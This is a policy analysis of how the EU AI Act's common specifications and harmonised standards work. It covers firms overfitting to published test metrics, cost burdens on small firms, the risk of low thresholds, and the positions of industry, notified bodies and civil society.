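Suppose a standard tests emergency-call software with ten published recordings of traffic noise. A firm trains its software on those recordings, and the share of critical calls it catches in the test rises from 65% to 85%, but the share it catches when the caller is crying falls from 80% to 70%. Every assessor who applies the standard will record an improvement, although the software may have become worse at handling emergencies.

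Roth and colleagues surveyed 74 prominent papers, published between 2018 and mid-2023, that measured an extra property such as fairness or robustness. Researchers tried to improve the system on that metric in 62 of the papers, but studied the effect on other metrics in only 48. Fifty-nine papers contained no advice on how developers should use the metric, and only one contained a concrete recommendation for improving the system overall. The survey does not measure how often overfitting happens, and it predates today's models, but it shows that drafters had little research to draw on when they began turning the Act's requirements into metrics.

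The same researchers say the Act rests on two doubtful assumptions. One is that each requirement has a metric that accurately captures it. The other is that changing a system to meet a metric will not make it worse overall.

A shared repository of public tests would let every assessor ask for the same results, but firms could train on the tests and overfit to them. An independent laboratory could instead keep the test recordings secret and replace them regularly, while the repository published only the kinds of disturbance, so that firms could prepare for noise in general but not for particular recordings. Assessors could also look at measures that the standard does not set, but this would bring back some of the latitude that the standard was meant to remove.

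### Ageing rules and small firms

When the Commission cites a harmonised standard, it must repeal the parts of any common specification that cover the same requirements, even if they are still technically sound. A provider that built its evidence around the specification's threshold might then find that the new standard has a different threshold or none.

Small firms can gain or lose from precise rules. Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a policy brief by Sweden's trade agency, notes that firms without a harmonised standard often face costly outside assessments. A clear rule can save them the cost of those assessments and of legal advice. But a compulsory test costs more per copy when a firm sells fewer copies. A €50,000 test adds €5,000 to the cost of each copy if the firm sells ten, and €50 if it sells a thousand.

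The 2026 amendments let small and medium-sized firms, and slightly larger ones, use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and require notified bodies to accept it. A common form should make files easier to compare, but an assessor may have to ask for more evidence if it leaves out something important. The amendments do not lower the level of protection that a small firm's product must provide.

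### Agreement on a low threshold

Precise rules do the most harm when the threshold is too low. If a common specification required call software to catch 75% of critical calls, an assessor who thought 90% was necessary would find it very hard to refuse software that caught 76%.

A lenient specification could also remove the assessor who might have objected, because providers of biometric systems and some product manufacturers may be able to assess themselves if they follow it in full. Roth and colleagues also expected that, under the liability rules proposed at the time, compliance with a standard would make it much harder for injured people to show that a product was defective.

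A member state that considers a common specification inadequate can send the Commission a detailed explanation, and the Commission must assess it and amend the specification "if appropriate". A harmonised standard that is too lenient is harder to replace with a common specification, because the Commission can use Article 41 only if it has not cited a standard on the same requirements. The Commission would apparently have to withdraw the citation first.

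### Who wants what

Technology companies mostly oppose common specifications. *Digital simplification package AI* (2025), a paper by the digital industry trade association DIGITALEUROPE, called for removing them from the AI Act. A month later, DIGITALEUROPE (2025) described the process for adopting them as "unclear and untransparent" and wanted strict conditions if the Commission kept them as a fallback. It preferred that the Commission pay for preparatory work on standards and cite finished ones more efficiently. Another industry paper, *Joint statement Common Specifications*, attributes some of the delays to constraints in the system of consultants who check draft standards.

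Industry has had some success with this argument in other product laws. The European Parliament's research service reports that, under a political deal reached on 9 June, the Commission may write common specifications without first requesting a standard, but only "as a measure of last resort" (EPRS, 2026). The AI Act is stricter on this point because the Commission must always request a standard first.

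Device manufacturers welcome detailed, binding rules for their assessors. In *Implementing act on uniform application of the requirements for Notified Bodies* (2026), MedTech Europe praised the Commission's draft procedural rules for making assessments more predictable and consistent, but asked for some clarifications. Manufacturers have more interest in limits on assessors' fees and review times than in rules on how well their own products must perform.

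Notified bodies want standards soon. Their association, Team-NB, warns that the delay will make assessments of AI medical devices more complex, and expects national arrangements to vary and bottlenecks to form before the 2028 deadline. It also wants notified bodies to keep making the judgements about evidence, so it would probably resist a second assessor who could overrule the first.

Civil society groups want democratic control over the thresholds for fundamental rights, and Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint to the European Ombudsman called for more openness. Common specifications would partly meet these concerns, because the Commission would have to consult the Act's advisory forum and submit its draft to a committee of member states. The Commission has appointed the forum, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*.
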